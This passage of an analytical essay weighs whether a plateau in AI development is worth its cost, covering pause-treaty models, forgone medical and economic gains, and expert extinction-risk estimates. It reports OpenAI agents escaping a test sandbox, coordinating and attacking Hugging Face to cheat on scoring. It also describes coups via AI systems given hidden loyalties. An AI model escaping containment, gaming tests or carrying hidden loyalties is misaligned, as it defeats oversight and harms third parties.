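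A long plateau makes this problem worse, so governments may need to enforce a halt and then limit the pace of development after it ends. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to limit the pace when a company knows more than its regulator and gains more from success, or loses less from failure, than the public does. The paper distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which means expanding a technology that may turn out to be dangerous and that nobody can scale back.

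Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company may go more slowly, perhaps because it has discovered a danger the regulator doesn't know about, and the public then benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule gives the public a better result in the worst case. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway through.

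This result covers the form of the rule, but not how strict the cap should be. A plateau is a cap that stays at the current level, which makes sense while people are learning enough by waiting. If they can learn about advanced AI only by building it, a complete halt gives up the knowledge as well as the benefits. The proof also assumes a regulator that acts in the public interest and can enforce the cap on everyone, which is a strong assumption when the developers are in rival countries.

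### How long rivals can hold back

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a mutual pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up.

During a mutual pause, both countries keep adding computing power. The gap in AI capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly broke the agreement could close it. After a year of pausing it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. This leaves the leader less time to discover the breach and respond, so inspections have to become more intensive and expensive. The agreement becomes unworkable once inspections cost either country more than it gains from cooperating.

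| Conditions | When cooperation stops being workable |
| --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | After 18.9 months |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | After 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | After 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Immediately |

These dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose the numbers for how much countries value survival and strategic control and had no evidence for them. The dates also depend on the assumption that briefly overtaking the other country gives a decisive advantage. In the scenario, a follower that cheated would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first after restarting. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

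The benefits of a mutual pause are just as uncertain. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A two-year pause lowers it to 7% if the first country to complete its AI transition makes everyone safe, for example by using its AI for defence. If the danger continues until both countries have finished, the same pause lowers it only to 79%, because the second country still completes its transition with weaker safety research. In that case, a pause barely helps unless it also changes how the less careful country develops AI.

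The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of the periods in the table. But the response time in Gan's model shortens because computing power grows, so a treaty that also stopped that growth could last longer. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want covers computing infrastructure, which would make it harder to negotiate but perhaps easier to maintain.

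Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much less in September 2026. Gan describes his proposal as a slowdown that could allow a year or two for research on controlling, understanding and testing AI. Amodei argues that today's systems have made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism, but points out that a regulator can't tell from it how productive the research is.

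Under the original assumptions, rivals could hold back for roughly a year or two, which would be enough if safety research were as fast as Gan assumes. If research cuts the risk by only 10% a year, two years would reduce a 20% risk to about 16%, and on the total view it would be best to wait decades more. Slower safety research therefore requires a longer plateau, which is harder for rival countries to maintain.

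### How a temporary halt becomes permanent

A halt that holds may be hard to end. In the simplest timing models, the wait always ends, but Bostrom gives two reasons why real people might keep postponing the launch.

The first is that people dislike immediate risks far more than distant ones. A swimmer may sincerely intend to get into cold water but keep waiting another minute. Governments could likewise postpone the launch each time its date arrived.

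The second doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. They can expect to live several more decades, so it suits them to give researchers a few of those decades before taking the risk. By then, a new group of healthy, middle-aged people has replaced them and has the same reasons to wait, so every generation could decide sensibly for itself and still die without the benefits.

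Bostrom thinks a halt is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. After decades of stigma, few politicians might want to argue for a restart, even if the technical problems had been solved. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Enforcing it could also lead towards tyranny.

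If the leading company pauses by itself, competition prevents endless delay because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive for that reason, but he notes that the current lead is only a few months. The pauses that are easiest to end are therefore too short for slow safety research, and those that could last long enough are the most likely to become permanent.

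How much this matters depends on the value of a permanent plateau. In the opening example, gambling at once was worth 80, and waiting thirty years for safer AI was worth about 92. If a permanent plateau is worth 40, waiting is still better if the chance of getting stuck is below about 23%. If a permanent plateau is worth only 1, that chance must be below about 13%. To support a halt, people who think a permanent plateau would be a catastrophe therefore need much more assurance that the halt will end.

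Bostrom suggests replacing an outright ban with a rule that lets companies build and release superintelligence once they meet certain safety standards. Nobody would then have to campaign for a restart. But he doubts that regulators could define the standards precisely enough, and standards that nobody can meet would amount to a permanent ban.

### When a stall ends without warning

A technical stall has the opposite problem, since it may end before anyone is ready. An apparent plateau in AI might be the limit of a single method. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could keep improving at some tasks while remaining unable to do others that a transformative system would need. Chess programs have likewise improved for decades without getting better at running a company.

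The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, and by some estimates it performs no more calculations per second than a single good AI chip. If so, a better method might need only a small fraction of existing computing power. AI research changed enormously between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, so ten or twenty years could be long enough for researchers to invent a new method and make it powerful. A stall in language models is therefore weak evidence that advanced AI is far away.

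A deliberate limit on the size of training runs might speed up the search for better algorithms, if researchers who could no longer build bigger models looked for new ideas instead. It could also slow the search, because weaker language models would give those researchers less help with programming and experiments.

An unexpected breakthrough would be especially dangerous after a long stall, because developers could apply it immediately to all the computing power accumulated during the stall. Much of the safety research from the plateau might also concern the wrong kind of system. In Gan's model, if half of early safety knowledge stops being useful as AI advances, the regulator can no longer keep both of its promises with a year of learning followed by normal development, even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

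During a technical stall, people would therefore be unwise to plan as if they had decades. They would have reason to work first on protections that don't depend on how an AI system works, such as secure data centres and agreements between governments on what to do if progress suddenly resumes.

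## How much medical, scientific and economic benefit a plateau would forgo

A plateau would not forgo everything people hope to get from AI, because medicine and the economy would go on improving, partly with the help of plateau-level systems, the AI that a plateau world already has. The loss is therefore a difference:

loss = benefits with transformative AI − benefits with plateau-level systems

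Bostrom's 97% threshold assumes that people have 1,400 years left to live if superintelligence is developed safely and 40 if it isn't developed. There is little evidence for either figure, and changing either one could change whether a plateau looks like a good outcome.

### Decades of medicine in a few years

The best-known estimate of the medical benefit comes from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

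He starts by claiming that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks someone clever enough could make hundreds more. A few researchers tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries were also made later than they could have been. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

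Amodei guesses from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

Amodei expects the benefits to include prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer deaths, and lifespans of about 150 years. Bostrom assumes much longer lives. At a lifespan of 150, someone in their early thirties would have about 117 years left, and Bostrom's simplest formula would give a tolerable risk of about 66%. Amodei adds that people who live that long might benefit from later advances and then live as long as they want, but he says biology may not allow it.

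### What slows biology down

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty replies that many of the obstacles are physical. Almost every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into a cell, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020.

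Biologists also know too little for an AI system to work out the rest. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work when moved into it. McCarty quotes a biologist whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. A system that only reads the data would struggle to find a fault like that.

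Amodei and McCarty both name slow experiments and poor data as the main limits, and McCarty also expects AI to speed up biology once better data exist. They differ on how soon a very capable system could get around these limits. Amodei thinks it would invent better ways to experiment, as CRISPR's inventors did. McCarty thinks researchers first need faster experiments and better measurements, partly because AI systems have to learn from the results.

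McCarty leaves clinical trials aside, but they may be the biggest obstacle. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Approval is faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

Those vaccines were a favourable case, because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. A drug against ageing would take decades to show its full effect. Amodei accepts this and hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would show much sooner whether a drug works. If nobody finds them, AI may speed up life extension less than any other benefit, and life extension is the benefit on which the case against a plateau most depends.

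Treatments also have to reach patients. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record here, since people generally use new drugs once they exist. This is more true in rich countries than in poor ones, where many people still die of diseases that doctors have long known how to treat cheaply.

### Drugs that AI has helped design

The first results from patients come from AI far weaker than the powerful AI Amodei describes. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that in a trial of 71 patients, lung function improved by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose.

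A trial of this size can suggest that a drug works, but it can't show that patients live longer. Phase III, the final stage of testing, began in July 2026, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). That was more than a year after Insilico published the earlier results, and the new trial will take even longer. Better AI would have saved little of this time.

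A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib is further ahead. It came from AI-guided discovery, according to Talent500's *Takeda's AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*, and met its goals in two phase III trials. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin (AJMC, 2025). Its maker, Takeda, planned to start applying for approval in its 2026 financial year. The pill may help many people, but psoriasis rarely kills, and other pills for it already exist.

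The two drugs show that AI can produce drugs that work in people without being transformative, and we would keep that ability in a plateau. But two drugs are too few to show whether AI makes success more likely, especially as companies publicise their successes more than their failures.

Newer systems are also better at the early stages. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's models designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 targets, with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked, although the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of the designs against one target worked, compared with 3.7%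 of those from human entrants in an earlier competition.

Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, so these results don't depend only on Anthropic's laboratory work. But the physical tests still take weeks, and finding a protein that binds to its target is only an early step in developing a drug.

### What medicine achieves without better AI

By Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, or three and a half years per decade. Most of the gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, so countries where few children now die can't repeat it. But progress against the diseases of later life has continued. Amodei notes that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and cancer death rates by about 2% a year for several decades.

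If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be 18% lower in ten years, 64% lower in fifty and 87% lower in a century. A plateau world would eventually prevent most cancer deaths too, but too late for most people now alive. Amodei's forecast for cancer, a 95% fall within a decade, would take about 148 years at that rate.

### What AI achieved in science in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it shows most clearly what AI can do when experiments don't hold it back. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The model found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians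 concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

OpenAI released the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two versions don't match. For example, an estimate in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different argument.

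Bastounis and his co-authors use a simpler case to show how a Lean proof can pass even though the written proof is wrong. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for the same proof in Lean. The chatbot produced a correct proof instead, which passed. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They accept that the Lean code supports the theorem but argue that mathematicians still have to check the written argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

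On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and the company revised another 14. The withdrawals are only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but more may follow. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification.

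Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

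The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. That supports Amodei's view that a shortage of able researchers limits progress, at least in mathematics. The proof also shows that AI can solve a famous problem without bringing much practical benefit.

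The autumn's main biological claim is harder to judge. On 23 September Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the first result from its new biology laboratory. About 950 copies of its AI, Claude, searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months.

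One of the copies found short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats sit beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. CRISPR has similar repeats, so the system might one day become a tool for editing genes. Feng Zhang, one of CRISPR's pioneers, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

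People also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a claim by Mestre, a University of Copenhagen researcher, that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, and that the new result matches the group's work. Anthropic denies his account. Amodei has said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system.

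If Anthropic is right, AI can do weeks of expert searching in a day, though Claude may have contributed much less if Mestre is right. Either way, people still have to do the experiments that will show what the system is for.

All these results came from systems that existed in 2026. If AI plateaued at the end of that year, mathematicians and biologists could keep using such systems and spend decades checking and applying what they find. This plateau would therefore forgo much less science than one at the 2023 level. The loss would be greatest in work that still needs better AI, such as planning a long series of experiments and noticing when a piece of equipment has ruined one.

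### How much economic growth is at stake

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ widely, mainly because they concern different kinds of AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He judged that AI could help with about 20% of work, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. He expected AI to cut the cost of this work by about 14.4%, and multiplying the last two figures gives 0.66%.

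That estimate is out of date because the AI agents of 2026 can do far more kinds of work. But Acemoglu's method suits a plateau well, since it estimates the value of a given set of abilities once firms use them. If, for illustration, the systems of late 2026 could eventually cut costs by 30% on 30% of all work, the same multiplication would give a gain of 9%.

Economists who predict explosive growth assume that AI can replace people in almost all work. At present an economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. In the simplest model, output is proportional to the number of machines, and the yearly growth rate is

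g = s × a − d

where s is the share of output that people invest in new machines, a is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If people invest 30% of output, 6% of machines wear out and each dollar of machines produces $1.20 a year, the economy grows by 30% a year. If each dollar of machines produces only 33 cents, growth is about 4%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are very productive as well as able to do every job.

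In their review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that the economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does today if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they thought nobody should be very confident of this. Their main reasons for doubt included regulation and physical shortages.

The work that AI can't do also limits the gains. If AI makes half of all work instant and free, but people still have to do the other half at the old speed, output can only double. It can rise tenfold if AI does 90% of the work, and a hundredfold if AI does 99%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which are also the ones a plateau is most likely to leave to people.

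Software already shows this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If these two figures describe the same projects, coding acts like about 36% of the work of a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast cuts the total work by about 23%, which allows 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more releases than without AI. Much larger gains would require AI that can also decide what to build, test it and get it ready for customers.

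### Gains that a plateau would still collect

*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of firms reporting any effect on profits from AI was flat at 37%. AI may not be worth much to the other firms. Or they may still be paying for software, training and reorganisation before the savings arrive, as factories did with electricity. Competition may also have forced firms to pass their savings on to customers, who would then benefit even though profits stayed the same.

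If firms are still learning to use existing AI, most of the gain from it is yet to come, and a plateau would not prevent it. Suppose existing systems could eventually add 9% to output and firms have achieved a tenth of this so far. Achieving the rest over twenty years would add just under 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. A plateau might encourage some firms to adopt AI sooner, because a firm that expects a much better system next year has reason to put off reorganising around the current one.

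The table compares that gain with faster growth, starting from an income of 100. The 2% and 10% rates come from Jones's model, and 30% is in the range that Growiec and Prettner consider.

| Case | Yearly growth | Income after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 122 |
| Ordinary growth plus wider use of existing AI | 2.4% | 127 |
| Fast growth from advanced AI | 10% | 259 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 1,379 |

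A plateau would forgo little if Acemoglu's approach still gives roughly the right answer for advanced AI, but nearly all the benefits in the last row if the explosive models are right. According to Jones, people who are already rich may value even those benefits less than a moderate increase in lifespan.

### What a ten-year delay would cost in lives

The medical evidence allows a rough estimate of the deaths a ten-year plateau would cause. Bostrom's figures imply about 62 million deaths a year. The estimate assumes that ordinary medicine cuts this number by 2% a year, the rate at which cancer death rates have fallen, and that the size and age distribution of the world's population stay the same.

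Suppose also that transformative AI speeds up medical progress for ten years, and that progress then returns to its ordinary pace. The ambitious case uses the upper end of Amodei's forecast, a century of progress in ten years, so medicine moves ten times as fast. The cautious case uses the 30% rise in software releases, so medicine moves only 1.3 times as fast. This assumes that laboratory work and trials limit AI's benefits as much as the rest of a programmer's work does now.

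A ten-year plateau would put a decade of ordinary progress before the decade of fast progress instead of after it. Yearly deaths would be the same after twenty years in either case, but more people would die in the meantime with the plateau.

| | Cautious case | Ambitious case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of medical progress with transformative AI | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| Fall in yearly deaths after ten years without a plateau | 23% | 87% |
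| Fall in yearly deaths after ten years of plateau | 18% | 18% |
| Extra deaths during the plateau | 18 million | 320 million |
| Extra deaths in the ten years after it | 12 million | 120 million |
| Total | 30 million | 440 million |

The estimate depends most on the speed of medical progress. If AI delivers 50 years of progress in ten, the lower end of Amodei's forecast, a plateau would lead to about 290 million extra deaths. The abilities of plateau-level systems make the most difference in the cautious case. If existing AI can also make medical progress 1.3 times as fast, a plateau would lead to no extra deaths in that case and about 410 million in the ambitious one.

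The other inputs matter less. If ordinary medicine cuts deaths by only 1% a year, the totals fall to about 17 million and 340 million. If every new treatment needs five extra years of trials before it saves anyone, both totals fall by only about a tenth, because the trials delay the benefits with or without a plateau. Trials make a much bigger difference if they limit how many treatments researchers can test at once, because that slows progress. If the faster progress reaches only half the world's people, both totals halve.

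A permanent plateau is much worse. Missing the one decade of fast progress would lead to about 140 million extra deaths over a century in the cautious case and 2.1 billion in the ambitious one, even though ordinary medicine would keep improving.

Faster medicine would have postponed these deaths, some by decades and others by only a year or two. The 30 million deaths in the cautious case are about 0.4% of the eight billion people alive today, and the 440 million in the ambitious case are about 5.5%. If each of these deaths counts the same as a death in a catastrophe, a ten-year plateau would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points in the cautious case, or 5.5 in the ambitious one, to save more lives than it loses.

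## How much risk of misalignment and concentrated power a plateau removes

Whether a plateau lowers the chance of extinction by enough to make up for the lives it costs depends on how dangerous AI would be if it kept improving, and on how much danger would remain if it didn't:

risk removed = risk with continued progress − risk with plateau-level systems

The same subtraction applies to the risk that a small group seizes lasting power, although a plateau probably removes less of that risk.

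### What experts think the chance of extinction is

Nobody can work out the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so researchers survey experts. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. It published the latest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 replies.

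The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Other groups have given very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience at Harvard before the event.

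| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
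| Harvard audience | Much the same, if AI development continues "unimpeded" | About 50% | 50.5% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. A world in which people survive but machines make all the important decisions counts toward the risk in the AI Impacts survey but not in the tournament. The tournament also asked only about the period up to 2100. Even within the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

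The rest comes mostly from who answered. People who go to an evening event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than average. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about what the field can achieve.

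Some company insiders give much higher figures. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for the first two, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

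None of these groups has a track record on the question, and their answers are opinions more than measurements. I would give more weight to the AI Impacts survey because it has by far the largest sample of people who know the technology. Its range of 10% to 18% is a reasonable starting point, though the risk could be much lower or higher. A government that thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the average, 18%, to calculate expected value, because the median only shows what a typical researcher believes.

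The survey figure also differs slightly from p, the chance of catastrophe if people attempt the transition. Someone who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, but the chance that anyone will build superintelligence at only two in three, must believe that an attempt would have about a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Where the estimates change the verdict

The table compares three estimates with thresholds from the calculations for people alive today. In each case the alternative is a permanent plateau, and γ is 2 in both of Jones's rows.

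| How the benefits of advanced AI are valued | Highest risk worth taking | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones: 10% growth, no longer lives | 4.9% | Gamble | Plateau | Plateau |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the deaths | 29% | Gamble | Gamble | Plateau |
| Bostrom: very long lives, with caution and impatience | 61% | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
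| Bostrom: very long lives, all years equal | 97% | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

If AI brings only wealth, whether a plateau is better depends on whether one accepts the risk estimates of the tournament's experts or those of the AI Impacts researchers. If AI also halves the death rate, both groups' estimates favor further progress, and only someone as worried as Irving would prefer the plateau. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, even Irving should accept the risk of further progress, and only an estimate close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares would favor the plateau. Better risk estimates would therefore settle the question for some people and make no difference to others.

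Many people who think about national security seem willing to accept only a low risk of an AI-caused catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American former officials and retired senior officers, most of whom put that risk at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

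### Which misalignment dangers disappear

The usual fear is of a misaligned AI system that plans, persuades and hacks better than people do. A permanent plateau removes this danger almost by definition, because nobody ever builds such a system.

A plateau also removes the fastest route to catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They feared a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster than people can check the results. In a plateau, that loop has either never started or run out of possible improvements.

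A temporary plateau only postpones these dangers, unless people use the time to make the transition safer.

A plateau would still leave the misbehaviour of existing AI systems, which was already a real problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it.

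The agents' attack on another company fits the definition of misalignment used here, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. It was much less serious than an attempt to take over the world, but it shows that agents well short of superintelligence can leave a closed environment, work together in large numbers and break the law in pursuit of a trivial goal. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would keep agents like these in use for decades.

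The people who build these systems don't claim that they are safe at this level. In 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed a threshold for severe misuse. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue models could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such warnings might also be good marketing. When asked about this in the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

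### Whether people could always recover

The case for optimism is that a plateau turns AI safety into an ordinary engineering problem. While the technology changes every few months, what developers learn from a failure is about a model they are already replacing. If the technology stops changing, they can apply each lesson to systems they will still be using in ten years. METR and Redwood could read what the agents had written to one another, so OpenAI and its competitors can now test for the behaviour those messages showed. Defenders can also monitor AI systems for problems using AI that is equally capable.

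Suppose plateau-level agents carry a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. If nobody learns anything, the total risk reaches 9.5% over a century and keeps rising. If people learn enough to cut the yearly risk by 10% each year, the total never exceeds about 1%, however long the plateau lasts. The 0.1% and 10% figures are invented, but the same contrast holds for any small yearly risk.

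However, AI can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. About 1,200 agents took part in July. If computing power for AI doubled every year, developers could run roughly a thousand times as many after a decade, or more than a million agents of the same ability. Banks, power companies and armies would also have handed more of their work to AI by then, so the same mistake would do more harm. People might find it harder to switch the agents off because so much would stop working.

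How much risk a plateau removes also depends on how close the systems of 2026 already are to being uncontrollable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If he is right, a plateau that begins one or two model generations later than expected might leave people living permanently with systems they can't reliably control, a very different outcome from a plateau at the 2023 level.

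I find the optimistic side more convincing about extinction than about large disasters. Killing or permanently subduing eight billion people would require agents to win a long conflict against opponents with equally good AI. Causing enormous damage is far easier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The botnet Amodei described would meet that threshold, though humanity could still rebuild.

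The comparison should still include the danger that remains under a plateau. In the first row of the table, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 4.9%. If the plateau itself carries a 2% chance of extinction from misaligned agents, it is worth 2% less, and that threshold rises to 6.8%. Someone who estimates the risk of the transition at 10% would still choose the plateau, but someone who estimates it at 6% would now choose the transition.

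### How AI could let a few people seize power

In a small poll by the website Cybernews, most of the 103 researchers who replied thought the biggest dangers would come from how people use AI rather than from AI itself, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe harms they expected from AI by 2030. That ranking doesn't measure the chance of a permanent dictatorship, because voters or courts can later reverse some concentrations of power.

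*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the worst case might happen. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers willing to fire, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and a ruler falls if enough of them do. If AI systems do all these jobs and obey one person, nobody is left whose refusal matters. After a successful coup, the new ruler could even replace the people who helped.

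Davidson and colleagues describe three ways for someone to get into this position. In the simplest, a head of state openly argues, perhaps during a war scare, that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody makes clear what the robots should do if an order is illegal. In the second, the head of an AI company has the company's systems build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which builds it into the one after, until systems with that loyalty are running the army's drones. In the third, a few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it to plan, hack or design weapons until nobody can resist them.

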